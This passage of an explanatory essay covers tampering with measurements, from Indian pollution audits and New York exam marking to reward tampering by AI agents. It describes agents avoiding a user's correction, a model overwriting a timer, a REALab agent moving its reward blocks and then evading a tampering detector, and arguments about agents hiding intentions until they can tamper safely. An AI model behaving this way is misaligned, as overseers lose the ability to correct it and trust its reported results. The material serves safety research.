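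The backchecks may also have improved accuracy on their own. Audit firms that had recently had a reading checked at a plant under the old rules became more accurate at such plants, even though those plants still chose and paid them. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

### From Gujarat to the rest of India

The pollution control board adopted much of the package. In 2015 it issued guidelines that require random assignment of auditors, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network that ran the trial. The board also accepted the advice to pay a predetermined fee, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* by 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes and supported the study.

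India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 adopted only part of the idea. They assign auditors at random and bar them from auditing projects in which they have a financial interest (Down To Earth, *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*). But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not address the conflict of interest created by how auditors are paid. The rules leave fees to any guidelines the central government may issue. If plants end up paying their auditors directly, the national scheme will differ from the one in the trial on a point that Duflo and colleagues considered essential.

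These reforms show that governments found the result persuasive, but they are not new tests of it. The trial lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the backchecks might eventually collude with the auditors. They also expect the details to vary by industry. For example, a financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books, so randomly reassigning auditors every year could be wasteful.

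The effect on honesty should generalize to more places than the effect on pollution. Auditors anywhere have less reason to please a plant that cannot hire, pay or dismiss them. But plants have little reason to pollute less after an honest audit unless the regulator acts on it. Gujarat's regulator did act, and in the year before the trial it had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten.

### Too many marks of 65

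Gujarat's auditors depended on the plants for their income, but teachers in New York changed exam scores even though they had no such payment to protect. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, studied the Regents examinations, which pupils in New York State take to graduate from high school. For most of the study period, teachers marked the papers of pupils at their own school.

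Marks run from 0 to 100. The standard diploma required at least 65 in five core subjects, and a lesser diploma, which the state was phasing out, required 55. A pupil could not aim for exactly 65, because only the markers had the chart that converted raw points into final marks. Honest marking should therefore have produced no break at the cutoffs, but too few papers scored just below 55 and 65, and too many scored at or just above them.

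To estimate how many marks teachers had inflated, Dee and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the distribution while leaving out the marks near the cutoffs. The curve gives an estimate of what the missing part would have looked like with honest marking. If $F_s$ is the actual share of papers with mark $s$, and $\hat F_s$ is the share on the curve, the estimated share of inflated papers at a cutoff is

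$$\hat\beta = \frac{1}{2}\left[\sum_{\text{just below}} (\hat F_s - F_s) \; + \sum_{\text{at or just above}} (F_s - \hat F_s)\right].$$

The first sum counts the papers missing from below the cutoff, and the second counts the extra papers above it. The two sums should be equal if teachers only moved papers across the cutoff, and in the data they nearly were. Averaging them makes the estimate more precise.

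Dee and colleagues applied this to 1.6 million core papers from New York City between 2004 and 2010. They estimate that teachers inflated the scores on about 6 percent of all papers, and on about 44 percent of those close enough to a cutoff for a small change to matter.

Honest corrections probably do not fully explain the bunching. A state rule required schools to mark maths and science papers a second time if they scored between 60 and 64, but correcting genuine mistakes would have moved some papers well past 65 and others down. Almost all the extra papers in these subjects were at exactly 55 or 65. English and history papers bunched as well, although the rule did not cover them. There was no bunching in the city's tests for younger pupils, which also had important cutoffs but which the state marked centrally.

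Like the threshold tests on Chinese air quality, this method would miss a school that added a few points to every paper.

### Taking the papers away

In February 2011 the *Wall Street Journal* published an analysis of the suspicious marks. That May, the state ordered schools to stop re-scoring papers that had narrowly failed. In June 2012, 164 of the city's high schools joined a pilot scheme in which teachers from other schools marked the papers at central locations. By June 2013 every school in the city used central marking. The table gives the estimated share of papers near the 65 cutoff whose marks teachers inflated.

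| June exams | Marking rules | Pilot schools | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Own school, with re-scoring | 73% | 62% |
| 2011 | Own school, no re-scoring | 17% | 13% |
| 2012 | Central in pilot schools only | 0.4% (not statistically significant) | 12% |
| 2013 | Central everywhere | None detected | None detected |

The large fall in 2011 came after both the ban on re-scoring and the newspaper story, so nobody can say how much of it was due to fear of exposure. The pilot gives a cleaner comparison because all the schools had the same publicity and were under the same ban. Schools were not randomly assigned to the pilot, but officials told the researchers that they had not targeted particular schools, and pupils in the two groups had similar earlier test scores. Dee and colleagues say they cannot tell whether central marking would have ended the inflation without the ban.

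The bunching disappeared under central marking, even though a teacher from another school could still have marked a stranger's essay generously. The new markers may have had no reason to help, or they may have been more afraid of getting caught at a central site. Developers use a simpler safeguard when they keep the tests out of a coding agent's reach, because the agent can no longer edit them.

### What an extra point did for pupils

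Many pupils benefited from the inflation. Dee and colleagues compared pupils near the 65 cutoff with pupils safely above it, before and after the reforms. They estimate that an inflated mark raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points. In an earlier draft of the paper, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2017) estimated about 22 points, so the exact figure depends on the analysis.

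An inflated mark also made a pupil about 10 percentage points less likely to complete the courses for an advanced diploma. This estimate is much less certain, and its margin of error just includes zero. The likely reason is that a pupil who fails has to study the basic material again. After the reforms, most of the pupils who narrowly failed retook the exam, and some then scored well above 65.

The two effects mostly involved different pupils. Of every 100 pupils whose marks teachers would previously have inflated, around 17 now missed out on graduating and around 10 went on to more advanced work. Most of the others either passed on a later attempt and graduated or would not have graduated anyway. A false record can therefore help the person it describes.

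### Why teachers did it

Schools' interest in protecting their own results does not seem to explain the inflation. Federal rules judged schools partly on Regents results from the 2002–2003 school year, and New York City began grading its schools from A to F a few years later, but inflation was already widespread in 2001 and 2002. Teachers inflated an estimated 60 percent of papers near the cutoffs in those two years, compared with 42 percent between 2008 and 2010. Schools that missed their federal targets inflated about as much as schools that met them, and schools with a D or an F inflated about as much as those with an A or a B.

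A randomised experiment gives the best evidence about pay. Between 2007 and 2010, the city offered some schools up to $3,000 per staff member for meeting targets that included Regents pass rates. Teachers in those schools inflated 41 percent of papers near the cutoffs, compared with 44 percent in the control schools. But the bonus depended on the whole school's performance, so a single marker could do little to earn it. A payment for each pass might have had more effect.

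Teachers also inflated marks in optional subjects such as physics and advanced maths, so getting pupils through high school cannot have been their only aim. The amount of inflation in a subject seems to have depended partly on who was marking, since it tended to persist at a school only when most of the subject's teachers stayed. Within a school, pupils with good behaviour records were more likely to get the extra points, which suggests that teachers used what they knew about the pupils.

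Dee and colleagues conclude that teachers mostly wanted to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing. They reached this explanation by excluding others, and they had no data on individual markers. Teachers might also have wanted to avoid arguing with parents or teaching the same pupil again. The evidence does count against the idea that formal rewards for teachers or schools drove the practice.

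This is a problem for a simple reading of Campbell's law, in which people falsify a number because their own rewards depend on it. It fits Campbell's own wording better, because he tied corruption to a number's use in decisions and did not specify who had to gain. Teachers inflated marks heavily at 65, which decided diplomas, but only slightly at 75 and 85, which mattered to some colleges. Inflation at 55 faded as the state phased out the lesser diploma. The stakes that determined which marks teachers changed were mainly the pupils'. Removing the bonuses and school grades would probably have made little difference, since teachers were inflating marks before either existed.

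Incentives for staff clearly did matter in the Chicago classrooms that Jacob and Levitt studied. The Chicago teachers may have needed a stronger motive than essay markers, because altering a pupil's answer sheet is plainly fraud, whereas an extra point on an essay can pass for judgement. A 2001 New York chemistry exam with only multiple-choice questions fits this explanation, though it is a single exam. It showed some score inflation, but less than similar exams did.

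People also falsify records to save themselves work. Dee and colleagues cite research from southern Italy, where teachers appear to have produced false scores by shirking the task of copying out pupils' answers. Some of Gujarat's auditors may also have been avoiding work when they reported that very clean chimneys barely met the legal limit.

New York was unusual in letting schools mark exams that mattered so much, but teachers outside the city also inflated marks. An early version of the research found that teachers across the state inflated 3 to 5 percent of papers. Dee and colleagues also cite a Swedish study in which teachers pushed marks over grade boundaries and the pupils who benefited stayed in education longer. The effects on pupils vary more from place to place. Another study cited by Dee and colleagues found that pupils from American middle schools where cheating had occurred were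 more likely to drop out of high school.

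## Theory: when an agent gains by tampering

New York's teachers inflated marks without any formal reward for doing so, and an investigator who looked only for people who profited would have missed them. Whether a learning agent would gain from tampering can be determined more exactly, because its designers choose the number it is supposed to maximise. If tampering would raise that number, the agent has a tampering incentive, though it may not act on it. Theorists have tried to find such incentives before anyone builds the agent, and to design agents that lack them.

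### Drawing a decision

The main tool is the causal influence diagram, a drawing of a decision problem in which arrows run from causes to effects. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) introduce it in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* with the example of a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat.

The recommendation is a decision node, because the program chooses it. The person's fitness is a utility node, a number the program tries to maximize. The right recommendation depends on how active the person is. The program cannot observe this, so it uses the step count from a fitness tracker. Activity and step count are chance nodes, because they are neither decisions nor utilities.

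Arrows lead from activity to the step count and to fitness, and from the recommendation to fitness. A dotted arrow from the step count to the recommendation is an information link, meaning the program has the step count when it chooses a recommendation.

The drawing only records what can affect what. To calculate anything, the modeller has to add probabilities for every node except the decision, given the nodes with arrows into it. The agent's policy $\pi$ supplies the missing piece, which is how it chooses given what it knows. The value of a policy is the expected sum of the utilities,

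$$V^\pi = E\left[\sum_{U} U \;\middle|\; \pi\right],$$

and an optimal policy is one with the highest value.

An agent has an instrumental goal to influence a variable $X$ if influencing $X$ is a means to more utility. This requires that the agent can affect $X$ and that $X$ can affect the utility, so in the diagram $X$ must lie on a directed path (a chain of arrows all pointing forwards) from a decision to a utility. No arrow leads from the calorie recommendation to the step count, so the program cannot gain by falsifying the count.

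Suppose the developers now change the program's job. It sends the person messages, and its utility is the recorded step count. Two paths lead to that utility:

$$\text{message} \to \text{walking} \to \text{step count}$$

$$\text{message} \to \text{shaking the tracker} \to \text{step count}$$

The developers had the first path in mind, but the second raises the count too.

If there is no path, there is no instrumental goal, but a path doesn't guarantee one, because an arrow means only that one thing can depend on another. For example, the person might ignore every message about shaking the tracker. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues therefore use diagrams only to show that an instrumental goal is absent.

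If every path from $X$ to the utility runs through an information link into one of the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence $X$ is to make it more informative. The calorie program might gain by asking the person to wear the tracker all day, because a more accurate step count leads to a better recommendation, but it would gain nothing by inflating the count.

Decision analysts were using influence diagrams by the 1980s. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes how later researchers extended them to several agents and combined them with modern causal modelling. Researchers have since used these models to study reward tampering and to define what it means for an AI system to be honest, deceptive or manipulative.

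### One diamond and two rocks

Everitt and colleagues first published their analysis of tampering in 2019 and revised it in 2021. They write the state of the world at time $t$ as $S_t$ and the current setting of the reward function as $\Theta_t$. The setting the designers intended is $\Theta_*$. The observed reward and the intended reward are then

$$R_t = R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R^*_t = R(S_t;\Theta_*).$$

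Both formulas score the same state of the world, so any difference between them comes from the setting.

Their main example is a small grid with one diamond, two rocks and a goal area. The agent pushes objects by walking into them. At every step it receives

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t}\times(\text{diamonds in goal}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t}\times(\text{rocks in goal}).$$

Each parameter is either $+1$ or $-1$. The designers want diamonds and no rocks, but both signs start out reversed, so the function rewards rocks. If the agent walks over the tile where the user stands, the user corrects both parameters. Two other tiles represent the parameters, and stepping on either tile flips the sign of its parameter.

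The designers assume that the agent will neither step on the parameter tiles nor walk around the user. Breaking either assumption counts as tampering, so an agent can tamper with its reward function just by avoiding the user who would correct it. The table gives the reward per step, calculated from the formula, once the objects are in place.

| What the agent does | Diamond and rock parameters | Objects in the goal area | Observed reward | Intended reward |
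|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks around the user | −1, +1 | Two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Lets the user correct it | +1, −1 | One diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Sets both parameters to +1 | +1, +1 | All three | 3 | −1 |

An agent that maximises observed reward will set both parameters to $+1$ and collect everything. Even if the parameter tiles were out of reach, it would do better by avoiding the user than by accepting the correction.

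Whether an agent gains by tampering also depends on the length of the episode. Suppose an honest agent needs 10 steps to deliver the diamond, while a tampering agent needs 30 to change a parameter and push in all three objects. Over an episode of $m$ steps, ignoring any reward collected on the way, the honest agent collects $m-10$ and the tampering agent $3(m-30)$. The tampering agent therefore collects more only if the episode lasts more than 40 steps. Since the diagram is the same whatever the episode's length, a path in it is not enough to establish an incentive to tamper.

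The grid also shows that whether an action counts as tampering depends on what the designers intended. Without the labels, the grid would be an ordinary puzzle in which stepping on a certain tile makes rocks valuable, and using that tile would be good play. Stepping on it is tampering only because the designers consider the tile part of the reward function and assumed the agent would leave it alone.

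### The paths to a false reward

The designers want the agent's action $A_1$ to earn reward by changing the next state of the world, $S_2$, which determines the reward $R_2$. An agent that tampers influences the reward by other paths. In the table, $\Theta^R$ is the setting of the reward function, $O$ is what the sensors report, and $\Theta^O$ is the relationship between the world and that report.

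| Type | Path | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None (the intended path) | $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$ | Pushing the diamond into the goal area |
| Tampering with the reward function | $A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to R_2$ | Stepping on a parameter tile |
| Feedback tampering | $A_1 \to \text{feedback} \to \Theta^R_2 \to R_2$ | Walking around the user |
| Input tampering | $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$ | Covering the camera with a picture of a diamond |

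Feedback tampering means influencing the people or data from which the reward is learned. Everitt and colleagues count it as a kind of tampering with the reward function, because it also affects the reward through $\Theta^R$. In one of their hypothetical examples, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to write its own update, which replaces the reward function with one that always returns the maximum.

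In the input-tampering version of the grid, the agent and the reward function both receive a view of only the four tiles above and to the right of the agent. Visiting a special tile adds a fake diamond to this view, as if the agent had taped a small picture to its camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling the whole view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. The reward function still works correctly, but it receives a false description of the world.

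If the agent and its reward function share a camera, the agent has some reason to leave it alone, because it needs the camera to see where it is going. The agent can block a camera that only the reward function uses without losing its own view. Likewise, the Xi'an officials who stuffed gauze into air samplers did not need accurate readings for anything else they were doing.

Even here, reward tampering is not clearly separate from gaming. Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from reward tampering, but they also describe input tampering as a special kind of gaming, in which an intact reward function receives false inputs. The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses "wireheading", an older term for much the same thing as reward tampering, and argues that it needs a different solution from other reward hacking.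 A better specification can fix a poor measure but does not help if the agent controls the measurement, so the paper calls for systems in which agents cannot gain control of their reward signals.

### Scoring the future by today's standard

Everitt and colleagues look for agents that would gain nothing by tampering, even if they were able to tamper. The researchers do not expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may get around most defences.

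The simplest remedy is to let the agent score imagined futures with the reward function it has now. At time $k$, the agent replaces

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\text{with}\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

This removes the arrows from future settings to the rewards the agent maximises. In the grid, flipping a parameter no longer makes a future with more rocks and diamonds look better. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the idea in 2007 for programs that could rewrite any part of their own code.

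However, the agent's future self will act on whatever setting it has then. If the agent takes this into account when it plans, one path remains:

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3.$$

An agent that judges its future actions by its current reward function expects them to be worse if that function changes, so it has a reason to preserve the function even if the function is wrong. In the grid, the agent walks around the user and gathers rocks. The remedy has stopped it from rewriting its reward function but not from avoiding correction. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a more general form of this danger, in which an agent can benefit from influencing people who stand between it and its goal.

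In the other version of the remedy, the agent ignores these changes when it plans and chooses each action as if its current setting would govern all its later actions. This removes the arrow from $\Theta_2$ to $A_2$ in the agent's planning, so the agent has no reason to protect the function or to change it. It will not go out of its way to avoid the user, and in the grid it gathers the diamond as intended.

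Both versions assume that the reward setting affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that the reward function scores the state of the world rather than the setting itself. For an agent that plans for changes, the setting must also reveal nothing about how the world will develop. These assumptions can fail. If other parties can read the agent's reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. If a user's corrections contain useful information about the world, an agent that plans for changes might provoke a correction to get that information.

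An agent that ignores possible changes to its reward function can also act inconsistently. It may push rocks into the goal area for an hour, then push them out again after the user changes the setting. It also doesn't protect its reward function from accidental changes, so the choice depends on whether designers worry more about those or about an agent that resists deliberate changes.

### Learning what the user wants

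A planning agent might accept corrections if it treats them as evidence. In direct learning, the agent maximises the intended reward $R(S_t;\Theta_*)$ even though it does not know $\Theta_*$. The user's feedback helps it estimate $\Theta_*$ but does not determine the reward. The causal diagram therefore has no arrow from feedback to reward. It also has no path from the agent's actions to $\Theta_*$, so the agent cannot change $\Theta_*$.

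Feedback now matters only through its effect on the agent's later decisions, so by the rule about information links, the agent's only reason to influence feedback is to make it more informative. If the agent knows that the user is trustworthy, it visits the user as soon as possible. This guarantee needs assumptions similar to those above. The feedback must not affect the world directly, the reward must not depend on the feedback, and the feedback must not provide useful information about anything except the intended reward.

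The main difficulty is that nobody observes $\Theta_*$. The agent cannot learn from experience how feedback relates to it, so the designers have to specify the relationship in advance. Designers often model the user as roughly rational, but feedback that the agent has already corrupted may not fit that model. If the model is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. Even with a correct model, the agent might seek information in harmful ways, such as forcibly interrogating the user.

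Counterfactual reward functions avoid having to specify this relationship. The agent predicts what reward function the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed safe policy, and uses that function to score what actually happens. In the grid, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have asked for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds wherever it is. This removes the arrow from the agent's actual influence on the user to its reward.

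This works only if the agent can learn how users revise reward functions, and if users revise them the same way in the real world and the imagined one. The calculation can require a lot of compute. The agent may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. That could be a serious fault, because the user might notice a problem only after the agent has done something unusual.

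Everitt and colleagues suggest combining this kind of learning with an agent that ignores future changes to the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, users can switch it off without giving the agent a reason to resist.

### Rewarding what the agent believes

None of these designs stops an agent from taping diamonds to the camera. One answer is to base the reward on the whole history of the agent's actions and observations instead of the latest picture. In the grid, the function could give a reward only if the agent takes one step up, then steps right and stops, so an agent that detoured to the fake-diamond tile would get none.

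A history-based reward leaves every arrow in the diagram in place but makes tampering worthless. It works whenever some fixed, non-random policy reliably does the task, because the reward function can reward exactly that policy. But designers who can write such a function already know the solution and might as well program it directly. History-based rewards also fail to protect the reward function itself, since the original function cannot penalize an agent that has replaced it.

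Belief-based rewards are more practical. The agent estimates the state of the world from its past actions and observations, and the reward function scores that estimate. An agent that has just taped a picture of a diamond to its lens can work out that the diamond is not there, so the picture earns no reward, provided the function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly.

That is a demanding condition, because beliefs are numbers inside the agent, and training can change what those numbers mean. Suppose the agent records 90 percent confidence in the first of two possibilities as $(0.9, 0.1)$. After further training, it might record the same confidence as $(0.1, 0.9)$, and an unchanged reward function would encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that plans for such changes may have a reason to stop its model of the world from changing, but an agent that ignores them has no such reason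 if its reward function stays fixed and its model affects the world only through its actions. In either case, beliefs cannot track progress that no observation reveals.

More recently, *MONA* (2025) proposes training an agent to maximise only the reward for its current step, part of which is approval from an overseer that looks ahead. The paper proves that an ordinary agent can have an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas an agent trained this way can have an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. The drawback is that long-term planning then depends on the overseer's foresight.

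The agent can still influence the overseer's current approval, so it could gain by misleading the overseer within a single step. Decoupled approval is meant to prevent this kind of influence by asking for feedback on a different action from the one the agent carries out.

Removing an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward function does not make that function good, because the agent will still pursue whatever the function rewards, even something worthless such as rocks.

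### Interference without an incentive

All these results concern agents that choose well given their objective. Ashton's dog, which learned to press a button that falsified a barometer, chose badly. In that problem, air pressure affects both the barometer and the weather, and the weather affects the reward. The barometer affects the reward only through the dog's decision to go out, so the dog could gain from influencing it only by making it more informative. Pressing the button makes it less informative, because the reading is then high whatever the pressure. A diagram of the problem would have shown that the dog gains nothing from a falsely high reading, but the DQN algorithm still learned to press the button, as if a high reading could cause good weather.

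When Ashton let DQN see the pressure, it avoided this mistake and found the best policy in all ten runs. In a second experiment, the pressure was hidden again but tended to persist, so the weather outside the window also gave the dog a clue. DQN still did badly, averaging 0.87 points against 3.58 for A2C. DQN kept its old strategy in eight runs, and in the other two it pressed the button unless the barometer and the weather both pointed to sunshine.

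The dog could not remember whether it had pressed the button, and Ashton accepts that giving it a record of its past actions might solve the problem. But designers of real systems often cannot be sure they have given the agent all the information that matters.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports a similar gap in an experiment where tampering was possible. Its agents could relieve their own needs, and the total reward from doing so had a proven upper limit. Solving the task was optimal at every setting the researchers checked, but agents trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, relieved their needs and ended the episode without solving it. A modest penalty for resetting those needs restored the intended behaviour.

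A diagram describes what an ideal optimiser could gain, but training does not always produce an ideal optimiser. An agent may therefore tamper even when honest work would earn more reward.

### Does a trained agent aim at reward?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). The diagrams put reward in the utility node, which represents what the agent tries to maximise. Turner argues that training with rewards does not generally produce "reward optimizers". He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward over doing the task when it can have only one, whether or not it represents reward explicitly.

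Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processing led to the action. That processing was probably about rubbish and bins, since the robot was dealing with them at the time. If the robot later discovers that the button causes these changes, Turner sees no reason to expect it to press the button itself, because its training hasn't strengthened any tendency to seek the button.

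Turner argues that training selects agents for getting high reward, but equally strongly for everything else that accompanies reward during training. If the goal is always the only red object in view, for example, training selects just as strongly for agents that approach red objects. He adds that evolution selected people for reproductive success without making it their main aim.

Textbook theorems guarantee that some algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward, even if that policy is to tamper. But these guarantees generally require the agent to try everything, and an agent that did so in the real world would soon destroy itself. Turner later limited the argument to algorithms, such as PPO, that adjust a policy directly without building a model of the world to plan with.

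Turner also argues that a capable robot would refuse to press the button, because it would foresee that pressing changes its aims and that the rubbish would then stay on the floor. Everitt and colleagues reason the same way about an agent that judges the future by its current reward function and plans for changes to that function. The drawback is also the same, since such a robot would resist a trainer who wanted to correct it. In a footnote, Turner quotes his colleague Quintin Pope, who expects the AI would probably seek control of the button to prevent changes it did not endorse.

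*When is reward ever the optimization target?*, an online discussion of the essay, contains several replies. Some systems do search for high reward. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, looks ahead for moves likely to win. Another method generates several answers from a language model and returns the one a reward model scores highest. Neither example implies tampering, however, because no move on a Go board can change the code that records who won.

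Another reply uses the example of two levers, of which only the left gives reward at first. A simple network trained on this choice learns to pull the left lever, and it keeps doing so after the reward moves to the right one. A network with a memory of recent rewards can learn to switch to the right lever after a few unrewarded pulls, say five, without any further training. The training algorithm did no planning, but it produced a policy that tracks reward.

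This refutes the claim that such algorithms can never produce policies that pursue reward. It does not show whether the policy would prefer a false reward to a completed task, because with the levers, getting the reward and completing the task are the same thing.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues go much further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), arguing that tampering is the rational solution for an agent that takes maximising reward seriously. Such an agent would also need to stop people from switching it off or repairing the reward, so it might behave well until it had enough power to tamper safely. The argument is strong if the agent aims at reward over an indefinite future, but Turner disputes that premise.

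Turner has since moved some way towards his critics. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he says he now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022. Language models learn the concept of reward from text before anyone trains them with rewards, so they may already have reward-seeking thoughts that training could strengthen. He still predicts that ordinary training will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer, and he classifies nearly all the observed cheating by language models as gaming.

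One commenter on that essay mentions a model that was supposed to speed up a program but instead overwrote the timer to return zero. Another commenter treats the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, which would make this input tampering. The model evidently interfered with the measurement, but nobody can tell from the act alone whether it was pursuing reward or just following its instructions literally. Turner says that nobody knows how to test reliably why a model took an action.

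The objection matters most for tampering that an agent has never tried. If an agent tampers by chance during training and receives a high reward, the update makes tampering more likely, whatever the agent was aiming for. Turner accepts this and advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI can foresee the effects of pressing it. His critics also want the reward process protected early in training, but they disagree with him about whether an agent that has never tampered would start once it understood that it could.

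Whether an agent gains by tampering depends partly on whether it keeps learning after release. *Two notions of a goal* points out that training and acting are separate in an agent with a training cut-off but happen together in one that keeps learning. Once an agent's training has ended, there may be no reward left to tamper with.

Recent work has begun to treat an agent's response to incentives as something to measure. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls causal influence diagrams descriptive and notes that an incentive outside the agent's decision problem has no effect on its behaviour, however one describes it. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) tests language model agents on different versions of a task. In one version, a permitted action helps the agent finish, and in another, the same kind of action is permitted but useless. If agents take the action more often when it helps, its usefulness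 has affected their behaviour, since the action is permitted in both versions.

### A Chinese city as a diagram

The same method can describe an institution. Before 2013, a Chinese city that wanted a good air quality record could decide how strictly to police its factories, how to treat its monitoring stations and what number to report. The air and the sensor readings are chance nodes. The utility is whatever the city's leaders gained from a good record, such as the "model city" title. Once private firms ran the stations, the city could also decide which firm to buy equipment from.

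| Decision | Path to the utility | Reform aimed at the path |
|---|---|---|
| Policing factories | Policing → air → reading → index → title | None (the intended path) |
| Reporting a number | Report → index → title | Automatic transmission |
| Spraying or blocking a sensor | Station → reading → index → title | Private operators |
| Buying from the operator | Contract → operator → reading → index → title | None |

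If a ministry official had drawn this diagram before automation, they would have seen that the reform would remove one path and leave the sensors exposed. The last row is harder, because an official can only draw an arrow they have thought of. The ministry had tried to keep cities from influencing the operators, so it may have believed that no such path existed. Leaving out an arrow assumes that one thing does not directly influence another, and any proof that an incentive is absent depends on such assumptions.

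The diagram also omits all quantities, so it fits both cities where reported pollution jumped after automation and cities where it hardly changed. The difference may depend on how far each city was from its targets, or on how likely its leaders thought they were to be caught. A modeller could add these factors as numbers or extra nodes, but would need evidence from outside the diagram. The operators also had their own interests, and representing them properly would require a diagram with more than one agent.

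Identifying the utility may be the hardest part. Someone drawing a diagram of a New York school might have chosen staff bonuses and the school's grade as the utility, although the teachers seem to have cared mostly about their pupils. The same problem may arise with a learning agent, even though its designers write down its reward, because if Turner is right, the trained policy may be aiming at something else.

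## Laboratory agents that can alter their own reward signal

Researchers can train agents in a simulated world to find out whether the agents learn to tamper with their reward. The researchers know exactly what happened in the simulation, unlike the economists who studied Chinese cities and Gujarati factories, so they can compare the intended reward with the observed reward at every step. Most simulated worlds are unsuitable, however, because the reward goes straight from the simulator to the training algorithm and the agent can't change it on the way.

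### Reward as the distance between two blocks

*REALab*, a 2020 paper by Kumar, Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, describes a simulated 3D world they built without that protected channel. The agent controls a figure that walks around collecting apples. The room also contains two blocks, and the distance between them along one axis is the agent's reward. After each step, the software moves one block to record the new reward, and the agent reads the distance. But the blocks are ordinary objects, so the agent can push them or carry them away.

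Suppose the base block stands at position 0 and the agent earns a reward of 1. The software puts a second block, the offset block, at position 1, and the agent reads 1. If the agent moves the offset block to 8, it reads 8, but the software puts the block back when it records the next reward. Moving the base block distorts later readings too, because the software keeps placing the offset block relative to the base block's original position. With the base block at −20, the agent reads a reward of 1 as 21 and a reward of 0 as 20.

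Kumar and colleagues describe this mathematically as a corrupt feedback process. At time $t$ the world is in state $S_t$. The agent takes an action and sends a query $K_t$ to a supervisor, which may be a person or a program. In ordinary reinforcement learning the query is simply the action the agent took. The supervisor's answer is the true feedback $D_{t+1}$, but the agent receives the observed feedback $\tilde D_{t+1}$:

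$$D_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, K_t), \qquad \tilde D_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1}).$$

The corruption function $c$ describes how the answer may change before it reaches the agent. In REALab, the simulated physics of the blocks determines this function. The function depends on the next state, $S_{t+1}$, which the agent's action influences, so the agent can affect its own score. When the feedback is a reward, $D$ is the intended reward and $\tilde D$ the observed reward.

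The same model also applies to human feedback. If an assistant permanently changes its user's preferences, every later rating reflects the changed preferences, much as every later reading is wrong once the base block has moved. Kumar and colleagues also imagine an AI system that manages an economy and earns reward for good economic indicators. It might change the survey methods so that reported unemployment falls while actual unemployment does not.

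### An agent that ignored the apples

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents on a REALab task called Unlock Door. A large room contains small apples worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 points lies behind a door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first.

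Kumar and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback differed by more than 10 at any point. Slight knocks to the blocks did not count, but a clumsy agent could still cross the threshold by accident. The researchers say they have no principled way to separate active tampering from carelessness, and they recommend comparing each agent with a baseline.

The baseline agent received its reward through a secure channel, so it had nothing to gain by moving the blocks. It still disturbed them in 6 percent of episodes. Its true return, the total it earned on the actual task, averaged 14.8.

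An agent that read its reward from the blocks tampered in 78 percent of episodes, and its true return was 1.0. It went straight to the blocks and carried them to new positions, ignoring the apples. The training algorithm had access only to the observed returns, which were on a scale roughly 300 times larger than in the secure setup.

The 78 percent figure is imprecise because the rate varied by 20 percent across three training runs. It also cannot be used to predict how often agents would tamper elsewhere, since the researchers had put the blocks within reach and moving them gave far more reward than any apple. The result does show that ordinary training can turn an incentive to tamper into tampering. It does not settle the dispute between Turner and his critics about agents that have never tampered, because this agent could move the blocks during training and the updates reinforced this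 behavior.

### Training against a detector

To penalise tampering, Uesato and colleagues trained a second neural network to detect it, using labelled examples from agents that tampered and agents with secure reward. They then trained a new agent on the ordinary reward minus a penalty that grew with the detector's estimated probability of tampering. The episode ended if that estimate passed 50 percent, so the agent could not keep tampering until its false reward outweighed the penalty.

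In advance checks, the detector had caught every episode with tampering by an ordinary agent that played no part in the detector's training. It had never cut short an episode by the agent with secure reward. When the researchers added the penalty to that agent's training, accidental tampering fell from 6 to 2 percent, and the true return hardly changed.

But the new agent, which read its reward from the blocks, learned to evade the detector. It tampered in 84 percent of episodes and had a true return of 1.2. Earlier agents had moved one block to where they wanted it. This one alternated between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and in 46 percent of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector.

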